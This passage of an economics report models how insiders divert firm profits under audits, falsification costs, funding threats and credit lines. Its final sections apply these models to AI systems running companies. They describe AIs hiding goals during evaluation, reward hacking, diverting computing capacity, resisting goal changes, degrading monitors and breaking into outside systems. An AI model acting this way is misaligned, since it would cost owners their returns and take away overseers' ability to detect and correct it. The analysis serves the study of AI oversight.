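Without an audit, the insider must owe a fixed amount, because if the payment depended on the income he reported, he would always report the income with the smallest payment. He must also be willing to ask for an audit when the contract calls for one, so his payment after an audit, plus the cost of the audit, has to be less than the fixed amount. Townsend shows, under some further assumptions, that the best such contract calls for an audit only when income is low. This resembles ordinary debt, where the firm pays lenders a fixed sum in good years, and in a bad year declares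 bankruptcy and opens its books. Shares need more auditing, because a shareholder's dividend depends on profit in good years too.

Suppose, as a made-up example, that the machine-parts company earns anything from nothing to $1 million, with every amount equally likely, so it earns $500,000 on average. When the founder can't make the fixed payment, investors pay for an audit and take whatever it finds. If an audit costs $100,000, investors do best by setting the fixed payment at $900,000, and they expect to collect $405,000 after audit costs. If an audit costs $500,000, the best fixed payment is $500,000, and they expect $125,000. If it costs $1 million, they can't collect anything.

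Investors can save money by auditing at random, as Townsend also shows. Suppose the firm earns either 0 or 100, the founder owes investors 50 when it earns 100, and they take everything if they catch him hiding profit. If the firm earns 100 and he pays, he keeps 50. If he claims it earned nothing and investors audit half of such claims, he also keeps 50 on average, so he gains nothing by lying. Townsend adds that if losing everything is unbearable to the founder, investors can make audits as rare as they like, provided there is some chance of one, which is Becker's argument for rare but ruinous punishment.

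However, Townsend assumes that audits always find the truth. Suppose instead that investors audit every claim of zero profit, but the auditors find hidden money only one time in a hundred. A founder who makes a profit of 100 then keeps 99 on average by lying, so investors can demand at most 1. Auditing more often wouldn't help, because investors already audit every claim.

### Making a false report expensive

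Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, assume instead that everyone can see the firm's result, but the insider can falsify it at a cost. For many forms of this cost, they find that the best contract without any falsification requires a fixed payment when results are poor. When results are better, the payment rises by less than a dollar for each extra dollar the firm makes. This contract is closer to a share of the profit above some minimum than Townsend's, which has the opposite shape, with a fixed payment in good years.

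Suppose it costs the founder 30 cents to hide a dollar of profit, because he has to pay for false invoices or sell goods too cheaply. If his payment to investors rises by 20 cents for each dollar of reported profit, hiding a dollar saves him only 20 cents, so he reports it. If the payment rises by 40 cents, he hides it. Investors can therefore take at most 30 cents of each extra dollar. If the company earns between nothing and $1 million, with an average of $500,000, they can expect at most $150,000. If hiding a dollar costs one cent, they can expect at most $5,000.

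Like the waste in the last section, the cost of falsification lets a founder whom nobody can catch promise outsiders part of the profit. If hiding profit is free, investors can collect only a fixed payment that the company can make even in its worst year. A company that never earns less than $200,000 a year could promise that amount annually, provided a court would enforce the promise, but a company that sometimes earns nothing couldn't promise anything.

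### Refusing to fund the next period

A founder who needs more money later has another reason to pay investors. Bolton and Scharfstein (1990) argue in *A Theory of Predation Based on Agency Problems in Financial Contracting* that investors can improve a manager's incentives by committing to end funding if the firm performs poorly.

These numbers are an illustration and don't come from their paper. A project lasts two periods. In each period it needs an investment of F and then earns 0 or 100 with equal chance. Only the founder sees the earnings, and he can keep all of them at no cost. He has no money of his own.

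At the end of the second period the controlling shareholder pays nothing, because investors have nothing left to threaten him with. The second period is therefore worth 50 to him, half of 100. After a good first period, he will pay investors up to 50 if they would otherwise refuse to fund the second. After a bad first period he can't pay, and investors have to refuse to fund the second, or he would always claim the first had been bad.

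Investors spend F on the first period. Half the time they then receive 50 and spend F again. They break even if

½(50 − F) = F,

so they will finance the project if F is no more than about 16.7. If they could see the profits, they would finance it up to an F of 50. Projects that cost between 16.7 and 50 per period are worth doing, but nobody funds them. Still, in the one-period version investors wouldn't fund any project at all.

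The arrangement also destroys value when it works, because investors close the firm after every bad first period, although the cause is only bad luck. If F is 10, each period is worth 40 more than it costs, and the project creates 60 on average instead of the 80 it would create if the second period were always funded. Investors who compete for the founder's business could be more lenient, asking for 33.3 after a good first period and funding the second period after a third of the bad ones. They would just break even, and the project would create 66.7 on average.

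Leniency also protects the firm from its competitors, which is the main subject of Bolton and Scharfstein's paper. If investors withdraw after a bad result, a rival has a reason to cause one, perhaps by cutting its prices, to drive the firm out of the market. More lenient investors discourage this but give the founder less reason to pay, and the best contract balances the two effects. In the example, a rival who forces a bad first period closes the firm every time under the strict contract and two-thirds of the time under the lenient one.

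Investors also have to keep their promise to fund the second period. They lose F on that period because the founder pays nothing at the end, so after collecting their 50 they would rather leave. If the founder expects this, he won't pay the 50. A court therefore still has to enforce the investors' side of the contract, which is much easier than policing the founder because anyone can see whether the investors have handed over the money.

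More periods raise the F that investors can finance, but only up to a limit. If investors always demand 50 after a good period and close the firm after a bad one, they can finance an F of up to 21.4 over three periods. However many periods there are, they can never finance more than 25, because they collect 50 only half the time.

### If he can fund the next period himself

The threat works only if the founder can't use the hidden profits to continue without the investors. Suppose F is 16 and he has hidden 100 from the first period. He can pay the 16 himself and still expect 50 from the second period, so he will give investors at most 16 for their money, not 50. That only covers what they spend on the second period, so they never recover the 16 they spent on the first. Investors foresee this and don't fund the first period.

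The assumption that the founder can't fund himself is hard to defend if hiding profits is free. A founder who hides his profits perfectly will have money after one good period, and in this example 100 would pay for six more periods. He might still be unable to fund himself if he has already spent the money, or if the next stage costs far more than he has hidden.

Investors are safer if they control something that his hidden money can't replace. Suppose they own the patent on the machine part and can stop him from making it. However much he has hidden, the second period is then worth nothing to him without their consent, so he will again pay up to 50.

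### A credit line that can run out

Closing a firm after one bad result is crude. In *Optimal Security Design and Dynamic Capital Structure in a Continuous‐Time Agency Model*, DeMarzo and Sannikov (2006) work out the best contract for a project that runs indefinitely. Its profits and losses vary around an average that everyone knows. The founder can secretly divert cash, keeping a fraction φ (phi) and wasting the rest. Investors can't tell whether a reported loss is real, but they can close the project.

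Under the best contract, investors keep track of the payoff the founder can expect from then on. Each dollar of profit he reports must raise this payoff by φ dollars, because otherwise he would gain more by diverting it. Each dollar of loss lowers it by the same amount. If the payoff falls to what he could earn elsewhere, investors close the project. He receives cash only when the payoff reaches an upper limit. Until then, good results reward him by making closure less likely.

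Investors can achieve all this with ordinary securities. The founder owns a fraction φ of the shares, and the firm has some long-term debt and a credit line. It draws on the credit line to cover losses and repays it from profits, and it pays dividends only when it has repaid everything it drew. If it exhausts the credit line or misses an interest payment, it defaults and closes. The founder's expected payoff is then

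O + φ(L − M),

where O is what he could get elsewhere, L is the limit on the credit line and M is the amount drawn.

When φ = 1, the founder keeps every dollar he diverts. Suppose the credit limit is $500,000, the firm has drawn $200,000, and he could get $100,000 elsewhere. If he draws the remaining $300,000, pockets it and lets the firm default, he ends up with $400,000, including the $100,000 from elsewhere. The formula gives him the same $400,000 if he runs the firm honestly, so he gains nothing by looting it. This holds only if the long-term debt is the right size. If the firm owed more interest, he would do better by looting it.

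Investors can get their money back on average even when diversion is free and invisible, but only as lenders. In that case (φ = 1), the founder owns all the shares that receive dividends, and outsiders hold the debt and the credit line. Outsiders can own some of these shares only if diversion wastes part of the money. If the founder keeps 70 cents of each diverted dollar, he has to hold 70 percent of the shares, and outsiders can own the other 30 percent. Similarly, in the falsification example, investors could take 30 cents of each extra dollar because hiding a dollar cost 30 cents.

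DeMarzo and Sannikov let the founder save diverted money in a secret account and use it later to make the firm's results look better. This doesn't help him, because they assume the account pays less interest than he would need to be willing to wait for the money. They also assume he has limited resources and can't overdraw the account. Without that limit, he could own the project himself and run it forever. Hidden savings do less damage here than in the two-period example because investors can close the project. In that example, they could only stop funding it.

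Better opportunities elsewhere also make the founder harder to restrain. If he is about as patient as the investors, the long-term debt and the credit line can together come to roughly

(average yearly profit)/(interest rate) − O/φ.

For a firm that earns $1 million a year on average, with an interest rate of 10 percent and φ = 1, the total is about $10 million if he has no alternative and about $7 million if he could leave for something worth $3 million. Very risky projects may get no money, even if they would be profitable on average, because the firm would need too large a credit line to survive its losses.

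Closure can also be partial. In a similar model in *Dynamic Security Design* (Biais, Mariotti and colleagues, 2004), the firm shrinks when it runs short of cash and pays dividends once its retained earnings reach a threshold.

The evidence for these contracts is mostly that they resemble real ones. DeMarzo and Sannikov report that credit lines made up 63 percent of corporate debt by dollar volume between 1995 and 2004. But firms would want credit lines even if nobody could divert anything, for example to cover uneven cash flow. Bolton (2014), in *Corporate Finance, Incomplete Contracts, and Corporate Control*, thinks that models of this kind have improved economists' understanding but still "lack operational and practical relevance". He says finance directors know that incentives and control are important but have mostly not used this theory to make decisions. The models show that such contracts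 could restrain a founder, but they are weak evidence that real contracts do.

### Lending where courts can't collect

Friedman and colleagues use a similar threat to explain why people lend to firms in countries where creditors can't seize anything. A firm that defaults generally can't borrow again, so the controller in the earlier examples propped up his firm after a moderate fall in returns, though he looted it after a severe one.

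Theft was costly in those examples. In this one it is free, and the firm is the same, with retained earnings of 100 and a debt of 40. To pay the debt, the controller has to leave 40/R in the firm, where R is the gross return. If he loots the firm, he gets all of the 40/R but loses his continuation value. He therefore pays only if his continuation value is more than 40/R.

| Return (R) | Continuation value needed, costly theft (m = 50) | Continuation value needed, free theft |
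|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.8 | 66.7 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 100 |
| 0.3 | 69 | 133.3 |

When diversion costs the controlling shareholder nothing, looting becomes much more tempting, because he can take everything at once. But he can also take more in later years, which raises his continuation value, so he may still repay the lenders. They then get their 40. The outside shareholders get nothing in any row, because he leaves in the firm only what it needs to pay the debt.

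The calculation also depends on where next year's money comes from. In the model of Friedman and colleagues, the firm starts every period with the same retained earnings, however much the controller took in the period before. But when theft is free, a firm that has just paid its debt has nothing left. A firm with a mine or a licence might still bring in another 100 next year. A firm that depends on reinvesting its profits would have to raise the 100 from outsiders, who would need a reason to expect repayment.

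### Who pays for a rescue?

Friedman and colleagues describe two cases from the Asian crisis besides the Samsung rescue. The controlling shareholders of CP Group sold businesses in Thailand and China, apparently to put cash into their listed Thai companies. The Salim group sold private assets in the Netherlands to rescue listed companies in the Philippines and Indonesia.

But the Salim group also moved money from a listed company in Hong Kong into a listed company in Indonesia. Some minority shareholders in Hong Kong complained that they were paying for the rescue, so for them this propping was diversion. A controller with several companies can protect his future gains in one by taking money from the outside shareholders of another. A rescue therefore shows that he values the firm, but he may not be using his own money to save it.

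Friedman and colleagues consider Japan the strongest evidence that propping happens systematically. Banks there provided capital to cash-short firms in the same industrial group. Here too, the money moved between linked companies and didn't come from a controller's personal funds.

### Is there more debt where governance is worse?

If debt restrains controllers when the law can't, badly governed firms should borrow more. To test this, Friedman and colleagues used ratings by the broker Credit Lyonnais Securities Asia, which scored firms in emerging markets from 1 to 100 on matters such as transparency and fairness. Among 447 firms, those scoring 10 points higher had debt-to-asset ratios that were, on average, 2.4 percentage points lower. Accounting for growth and for differences between countries cuts this gap to 1.5 points, significant only at the 10 percent level. Among the 356 non-financial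 firms with full data, the same comparison gives a gap of 2.3 points, significant at the 1 percent level.

They found a similar pattern in a larger set of firms with cruder measures of governance.

| Non-financial firms in Asia | Number of firms | Difference in debt ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Listed on a major US exchange | 3,319 | 7.9 points lower |
| Audited by one of the six largest accounting firms | 3,319 | 3.4 points lower |
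| Active in more than one industry | 3,319 | 2.5 points higher |
| Controlled through a pyramid | 1,737 | 2.2 points higher |

The result with the ratings also comes from Asian firms. In Western Europe the relationship is much weaker, and firms with a US listing have more debt. This could be because European courts give lenders other protection, but then Latin American firms should show the same pattern as Asian firms, and they don't. Friedman and colleagues think the sample of about 300 Latin American firms is probably too small to tell.

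The relationship between governance and debt doesn't show that debt restrains anyone. A badly governed firm may borrow because nobody will pay a fair price for its shares. Friedman and colleagues point out that firms in several industries may borrow more because their revenue is steadier. They assume that a controller's tastes determine a firm's governance, independently of its debt, and they had no way to test this. They write that they are "not confident that these regressions are properly identified", meaning that the estimates may not measure the effect of governance on debt. An earlier draft, *Propping and Tunnelling* (Friedman, Johnson and Mitton, 2003), which covered 441 firms, says that much more work is needed. The broker also chose firms that interested international investors, so the worst-governed firms may be missing from the sample.

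Their test using the Asian crisis comes closer to the theory. Nobody can observe propping directly, because controllers can easily hide transfers and the shareholders who benefit don't complain. Friedman and colleagues assume that a pyramid, which makes it easier to move money out of a firm, also makes it easier to move money in. If so, debt should have hurt pyramid firms less during the crisis, because investors expected controllers to rescue those firms.

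Share prices fit this prediction. Between July 1997 and August 1998, an additional 10 percentage points of debt was associated with a share return 4.4 points lower among 184 firms outside pyramids, but only 1.9 points lower among 121 pyramid firms. The gap between the two groups is just significant at the 5 percent level. Pyramid firms with little debt did worse than similar firms outside pyramids, as we would expect if pyramids also make diversion easier.

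But investors may have expected somebody else to rescue the pyramid firms. Many belonged to large families with close ties to banks and governments, and a loan from a friendly bank would have protected the share price just as well. Also, although courts didn't stop the controllers in the study, newspapers reported some of their transfers. The study supports the idea that future gains can restrain a controller, but it can't show how strong that restraint would be if he could hide all his transfers.

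### Keeping a good name for the next sale

A founder who wants to sell more shares later also has a reputation to lose. Gomes (2000), in *Going Public without Governance*, argues that concern for their reputation lets controlling shareholders commit themselves not to expropriate minority shareholders, even where no formal protection exists.

Suppose the founder has a 40 percent stake, can divert profit at no cost, and plans to sell half his stake next year. If the company reports a profit of $1 million, buyers will value it at $10 million and pay him $2 million for the shares. If it reports no profit, they will value it at $6 million and pay him $1.2 million. Diverting this year's profit would gain him $600,000 from the other shareholders but lose him $800,000 on the sale, so he leaves the profit in the company.

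If buyers can't detect diversion, they can't tell whether a low profit reflects a bad year or theft, so an honest founder who has a bad year loses the same $800,000. A dishonest founder can safely take small amounts. If profit normally varies by $300,000 from year to year, buyers won't notice a missing $50,000. Reputation should therefore prevent large thefts better than small ones.

This restraint can also fail if buyers know which sale will be his last. After that sale, he has no future buyers to give him a reason to hold back. The last buyers expect him to take everything, so they pay almost nothing for the shares. He therefore has no reason to hold back before that sale either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier sale. Reputation can still restrain him if nobody knows which sale will be the last, or if buyers think he may be honest by nature, because he then gains by behaving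 as an honest man would. The threat in the two-period example avoids this problem because the contract obliges investors to fund a last period on which they lose money.

Johnson and Shleifer's doubts about reputation apply here too. But default is a clearer signal than low profit, because every lender can see that a firm has missed a payment, even if none can tell why.

### What the founder still needs from them

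In the two-period example, investors could demand 50 because the founder would lose 50 without them. Suppose he finds a way to do without their patent, perhaps by designing a different part, so that the second period would be worth some amount to him without them. They can then demand only 50 minus that amount, and they will finance an F of up to a third of what they can demand.

| Second period without the investors is worth | Most they can demand | Largest F they will finance |
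|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 16.7 |
| 20 | 30 | 10 |
| 30 | 20 | 6.7 |
| 50 | 0 | 0 |

The controlling shareholder hides his profits perfectly in every row of the table, so what investors can collect depends entirely on how much he still needs them. Money gives them little leverage, because he can replace it with the profits he has hidden. A patent, a licence or a right to close the firm gives them more, as long as he can't copy it, buy it secretly through somebody else or persuade a court to take it away.

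Investors also have to be willing to carry out their threat to close the firm. Closing a profitable firm usually costs them money, and a founder who expects them to give in will keep the money he owes them. DeMarzo and Sannikov find that the best credit line is smaller when investors can recover more by closing the firm. Investors lose little by closing it if they can sell the machines or hire another manager who is just as good. If the founder is far better than any replacement, closing the firm may cost them more than he has taken.

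## Would highly capable AI controllers face such low costs?

The earlier sections assumed that the founder could hide diversion at almost no cost. An AI system that ran a company might actually be able to do this, and it might be just as hard to replace. In 2019 an economist and an AI researcher argued about whether owners would lose by employing such an agent. Neither used the models of diversion, but those models help show where the two disagreed.

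### Do owners lose more to abler agents?

In *What failure looks like* (2019), the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described how things might go wrong. He expects people to train AI systems on goals that are easy to measure, such as profit, and thinks these measures will gradually diverge from what people want. Investors will "own" shares in ever more profitable companies, while advisers manipulate them into thinking their money is affecting the world. Some AI systems may also seek influence. They would look useful and harmless at first to gain it, then stop cooperating once people could no longer recover from a widespread failure. In one of his examples, an automated company takes the money and runs.

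The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, on Overcoming Bias, that the large literature on agents has not found that smarter agents cause more trouble, all else equal. Its models usually assume that the agent reasons perfectly, and the owner's losses are still modest. Hanson expects an agent that does twice as much to produce roughly twice the value and twice the loss, which leaves the owner better off. He doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch who needs someone to manage the kingdom would be safer with less capable advisers. He thinks anyone who believes that AI is different has to supply the argument.

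In the comments on Overcoming Bias, Christiano answered that these models also assume a perfectly rational owner. An owner who can't follow the agent's reasoning is in much the same position as one who lacks information, and missing information causes agency losses. He added that the young monarch is worse off when the neighbouring king gets cleverer advisers, because the child then has to hand over more decisions to keep up. Hanson replied that only certain information matters, such as what the agent can do and how hard it is trying. He also said that some models pair a limited owner with a perfectly rational agent and don't produce huge losses. But economists have written very few such models, so they are weak evidence about an agent far more capable than its owner.

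The founder of the machine-parts company reasons perfectly in every model of diversion, but the amount he takes ranges from nothing to the whole profit. So Hanson is right that rationality alone doesn't ruin the owners. But his "all else equal" holds the cost of diversion fixed, and skill at hiding diversion lowers that cost. The table uses the quadratic cost function and a 40 percent stake, and assumes that a more capable controller doubles the profit.

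| Profit | k | Share diverted | Outside shareholders receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | 4 | 15% | $510,000 |
| $2 million | 4 | 15% | $1,020,000 |
| $2 million | 2 | 30% | $840,000 |
| $2 million | 1 | 60% | $480,000 |
| $2 million | 0.6 | 100% | $0 |

The second row is Hanson's case, where gains and losses both double. Outsiders still gain if k halves, and k has to fall by almost three-quarters before they lose. But when k is 0.6, they get nothing, however large the profit is. Hanson and Christiano needed to settle whether ability raises profit faster than it lowers the cost of diversion, and neither offered figures.

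Stuart Armstrong objected in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* (2019) that real child monarchs have often done badly. Richard III, the "protector" of Edward V of England, deposed him and probably had him killed. Athitayawong, the ten-year-old king of Ayutthaya, lasted 36 days before his main administrator removed him. A reader pointed out that a list of victims proves little, because if advisers depose adult rulers just as often, the gap in wisdom makes no difference. Armstrong gave no rates, but his main point doesn't depend on the list. He argues that losses look modest in economics because institutions punish gross misconduct, so Hanson has assumed that they could also catch and punish a powerful AI. In the models of diversion, that amounts to assuming p and the fine are large enough.

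Hanson also lists conditions that do make agents harder to manage, and AI seems likely to change several of them. Unique agents cause more trouble, but an AI system is easy to copy, so owners could have many equivalent agents competing for the work. Agents that can coordinate also cause more trouble, and copies of one system may coordinate more easily than human managers do. We can't tell from his list which effect is larger.

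### What stake would an AI have?

An AI that ran the machine-parts company would own no shares, but developers can train an AI to pursue profit that it will never own. Because α is in the model only to reflect how much the founder values his dividends, such an AI could act as if α were above zero. If α were set to zero because the AI owns no shares, the AI would divert half the profit at k = 2.

Suppose the AI behaves as though a dollar of profit for the shareholders is worth a to it and a diverted dollar is worth v. (The human founder has a = 0.4 and v = 1.) Its stopping rule is then

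cₛ = v − a.

If v is no greater than a, the AI takes nothing, even when diversion is free and undetectable. If v is slightly greater, the amount it takes depends heavily on the cost of diversion. An AI with v = 1 and a = 0.95 takes about 1 percent of the profit at k = 4 and 50 percent at k = 0.1. By lowering k, greater capability therefore makes small flaws in an AI's aims more expensive for the owners. Outsiders can look up the founder's 40 percent stake in the share register, but they have no similar record of an AI's v and a.

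*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) argues that incentive pay, the usual remedy, "has no purchase" on an artificial agent, which leaves monitoring and built-in limits on what the agent can do. That seems right about giving the agent shares, but training does part of what pay does for a manager and can go wrong in a similar way. The same work describes an agent that is told to resolve customers' tickets quickly and closes them unresolved.

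Wang and Huang (2026) model this problem in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. An AI divides its effort among many qualities of its work, and the owner's tests measure only some of them. The AI behaves as if it gave weight λ to its test score and 1 − λ to the owner's real aims, though Wang and Huang don't claim that it literally wants anything. (This λ is unrelated to the legal cap in an earlier section.) They prove that the AI neglects what the tests miss, whatever method its developers used to train it.

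They also argue that the problem grows without bound as AI systems use more tools. Each tool adds a quality to check, and each pair of tools may add another, so the number of qualities grows roughly with the square of the number of tools. If testing grows only in proportion to the number of tools, it covers a shrinking share of them.

But in their model, less coverage doesn't always mean a larger loss. The table is a new calculation that assumes five tests per tool, equally important qualities, and returns that grow with the square root of effort. The loss is the shortfall from the best result the same effort could achieve.

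| Tools | Qualities that matter | Measured | Loss if λ = 0.5 | Loss if only the score counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 55 | 91% | 1% | 5% |
| 100 | 5,050 | 10% | 3.5% | 69% |
| 1,000 | 500,500 | 1% | 0.5% | 90% |

With λ = 0.5, the loss rises and then falls as the tests cover less, because an AI that is barely tested mostly follows the aims it shares with the owner. The loss becomes severe only if the AI shares almost none of the owner's aims. We can therefore infer little about the size of the distortion from Wang and Huang's proof that it is inevitable, since the size depends mainly on λ. They propose estimating λ by comparing how an AI behaves with and without evaluation, but this would be hard if the AI could tell the difference.

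### Diversion that nobody punishes

*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements paper, contains the model closest to those in this report. In it, a company's AI diverts computing capacity instead of cash. The AI can use capacity for the company's work or for an unauthorised task that raises a score, such as passing a test without solving the underlying problem. The owner knows the AI's objective but can't control how it uses the capacity.

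The AI values the company's expected profit as well as its score. It diverts an amount of capacity b, up to the point where

m·Πₐ = ψ/(b₀ + b).

On the left side, Πₐ is the extra profit from one more unit of useful work, and m is the fraction of profit that people expect to keep after allowing for the risk of a disaster that hits every company. The right side is the extra score from diverting one more unit, where ψ (psi) and b₀ are constants. In a made-up example where the company has 100 units of capacity, ψ = 30, b₀ = 10, m = 1 and Πₐ = 1, the AI diverts 20 units.

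This basic version has no court or auditor, and hiding diversion costs nothing. The AI still stops at 20 units because each further unit adds less to its score, much as Jensen and Meckling's manager gets less satisfaction from each extra perquisite. Free concealment therefore need not lead to full diversion when the gains from each extra unit diminish. If every diverted unit added the same amount to its score, the AI in this example would take everything or nothing.

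Market prices can reduce diversion further. When AI systems throughout the economy divert capacity, companies have less use for workers and wages fall, which makes the remaining useful work more profitable. If this raises Πₐ to 1.2, the AI diverts 15 units. But Pinter also assumes that widespread diversion makes a common disaster more likely, which would destroy profits without affecting scores. If that risk lowers m to 0.8, with Πₐ back at 1, the AI diverts 27.5 units. The economy can therefore settle at either a low or a high level of diversion. At the high level, each AI diverts a lot partly because the others' diversion makes useful work less rewarding.

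This restraint depends on the AI giving some weight to profit. An AI that gave weight only to its score would divert all 100 units at any wage. To gauge the magnitudes, Pinter asked frontier AI models for plausible values, and their central answers implied low diversion and little extra risk. He calls the exercise exploratory. It measures what AI models write about AI, which isn't evidence of how AI systems would treat a company.

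### Can a court punish an AI?

A fine deters the founder because he would rather keep the money. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, point out that an AI today has no property to lose, because the law treats the AI itself as property. They also doubt that threatening to shut it down would work. They expect a company to switch off or retrain any AI that shares only 40 percent of the company's goals if it could have one that shares 80 percent. An AI with different goals would know this, so it would expect to be replaced however well it behaved.

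Suppose continuing to run is worth 100 to such an AI, and diversion carries a 50 percent chance of getting caught and shut down. If the AI would otherwise have kept running, it expects to lose 50 by diverting, but if it already thinks it has a 90 percent chance of being replaced, it expects to lose only 5. In the second case it is in nearly the same position as the controller with no continuation value, who loots the firm.

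Salib and Goldstein would give AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for harm. They argue that a right not to be switched off wouldn't be enough, because people couldn't credibly promise to respect it as AIs grew more powerful. Promises made in contracts are more credible because both sides gain from each contract. For example, people might promise computing power to an AI in return for a cure for a disease. The AI would then lose the value of all its future deals if it turned on them.

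In the models, these rights raise the AI's continuation value and give it property that a court could seize as a fine. They also weaken investors' threat to refuse further funding, because an AI with its own property might be able to fund itself. The proposal also depends on people having something worth buying. Salib and Goldstein think this will remain true for longer than many expect, because AI labour may become so valuable that it is worth leaving some tasks to humans. They accept that catastrophic conflict could still happen.

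Christiano commented on Overcoming Bias that property rights aren't that secure. Another reader replied by quoting an earlier, more hopeful argument of Hanson's that if robots keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with people, human property could be safe even when people have no useful skills left.

### Who would pay the fine?

A court also has to know which AI to punish. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib treat this as a problem that comes before any rule on liability in *How to Count AIs* (2026). An AI can run in several data centres at once, copy itself and work with systems from other developers. Their summary on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Why Law Needs a New Entity to Govern AI Agents* (2026), proposes the "A-corp", a company that humans own and AIs run. The state would record the company's owners and issue it a digital key that links its money and computing power to its name.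 If AIs need money and computing power whatever their goals, a court could influence them by taking these away.

The A-corp would raise p, because detecting a harm doesn't help much if nobody can say who caused it. It would also put a known pool of assets within a court's reach. That works well if the AI has cheated a customer, but less well if it has diverted money from its own shareholders, because the company's assets belong to them. If the AI moves $100,000 out of reach and a court fines the A-corp $500,000, the shareholders lose $600,000. The AI loses only the use of the $500,000 and keeps whatever it has hidden outside the register.

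Arbel and his co-authors expect A-corps to develop good internal governance, because those whose agents work at cross-purposes will run out of resources. This gives the AI that holds the key a reason to supervise the agents under it. Such supervision is one of the problems Noam Kolt examines in *Governing AI Agents* (2025). But agents can agree on a goal that the shareholders don't share, so a well-organised A-corp might be better at diverting money from its owners.

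Shruti Rajagopalan would instead keep a human answerable for the AI. In an abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), she argues that non-human legal persons, from corporations to Hindu idols, have always acted through human officeholders who could legally be questioned and replaced. Declaring an AI a person would not by itself provide a representative, assets or a way to stop it. She would borrow from the rules for aircraft, ships and driverless cars, which require registration, proof that someone can pay for damage, and a way to suspend the activity. In the models, this moves the fine to a person who has something to lose. That person doesn't choose how much the AI diverts, but now has a reason to pay for monitoring. Registration does nothing about an agent that nobody registers, and Rajagopalan finds that existing liability law fails in those same cases,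 where no developer or user can be identified.

Argentina may test some of these ideas. In May 2026 its government sent Congress a bill to create "automated companies", which President Javier Milei promoted as non-human corporations. CNA's *Argentina's plan for AI-run companies can't avoid humans* reports that, according to lawyers, the bill would still require a human administrator. The bill also makes the company liable for damage its AI causes. It was still in committee in late September, according to Pessarini's *Milei y su plan de crear un «laboratorio de impunidad artificial»*. The academic proposal behind the bill included insurance, a committee of humans who would share liability, and an off switch, but a critic Pessarini interviewed said the bill doesn't specify them. A lawyer also told her that if an algorithm had made the decision, courts would struggle to show that even a named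 human was at fault. If he is right, the administrator also faces a low p and has little reason to watch the AI closely.

### Do monitors keep up?

Better AI also makes auditors better. In the earlier example of a founder who pays to hide a transaction, his chance of getting caught, p, was inversely proportional to his skill, θ. If AI makes controllers ten times better at hiding transactions and auditors correspondingly better at finding them, p stays the same.

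Christiano doubts that this balance would last. Suppressing influence-seeking AIs requires some advantage in knowledge over them, and once people lose it, the monitors have to be AIs too. Those monitors might then seek influence themselves. Their independence from one another matters as much as their skill. Two auditors who each catch 90 percent of diversions together catch 99 percent if their mistakes are unrelated, but still only 90 percent if they are copies of one model and miss the same things.

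Owners have one advantage that outside shareholders never had over the founder. Wang and Huang note that developers often know exactly how their scoring system responds to each quality of an AI's work. They can therefore predict before releasing the AI which qualities it will neglect and which it will overdo, such as flattering users or writing at length. But predicting this requires a list of the qualities that matter, and it's much harder to list every way a company can lose money.

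Current AI systems sometimes work against the people they act for. An early study by Phelps and Ranson (2023) found that agents built on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 overrode the aims of the person they were shopping for in a simple online task. GPT-3.5 responded more subtly to changes in who knew what, so this small comparison doesn't suggest that GPT-4, the more capable model, was better at exploiting information the other side lacked. Both models are now far out of date, but Salib and Goldstein cite later tests in which AI systems resisted changes to their goals or concealed their goals during evaluation.

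AI systems have also harmed outsiders. According to Pessarini, OpenAI models infiltrated Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, as well as Australian government portals, including a health database. Pinter cites the Hugging Face attack as an example of one company's AI agents imposing costs on other companies.

We can't estimate p from these incidents because, as with corporate fraud, we only know about the ones somebody discovered. Breaking into other organisations' systems is also different from taking the profits of a company the AI runs.

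Paying for more monitoring may help less than owners expect. In one version of Pinter's model, owners can pay for monitoring that makes diversion less attractive to their AIs. If every company does this, more AI capacity goes into useful work, companies want more workers, and wages rise. Higher wages make useful AI work less profitable, which cancels part of the improvement. Pinter finds that people can still gain if companies pay for the monitoring by buying slightly less AI capacity.

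Much more capable AIs might attack the monitoring itself. Wang and Huang suggest that above some level of ability, an agent stops gaming its evaluation and starts to degrade it. If so, the AI would choose p instead of responding to a value set by the owner. This is a conjecture, and they have worked out only part of the mathematics and don't know where the threshold is.
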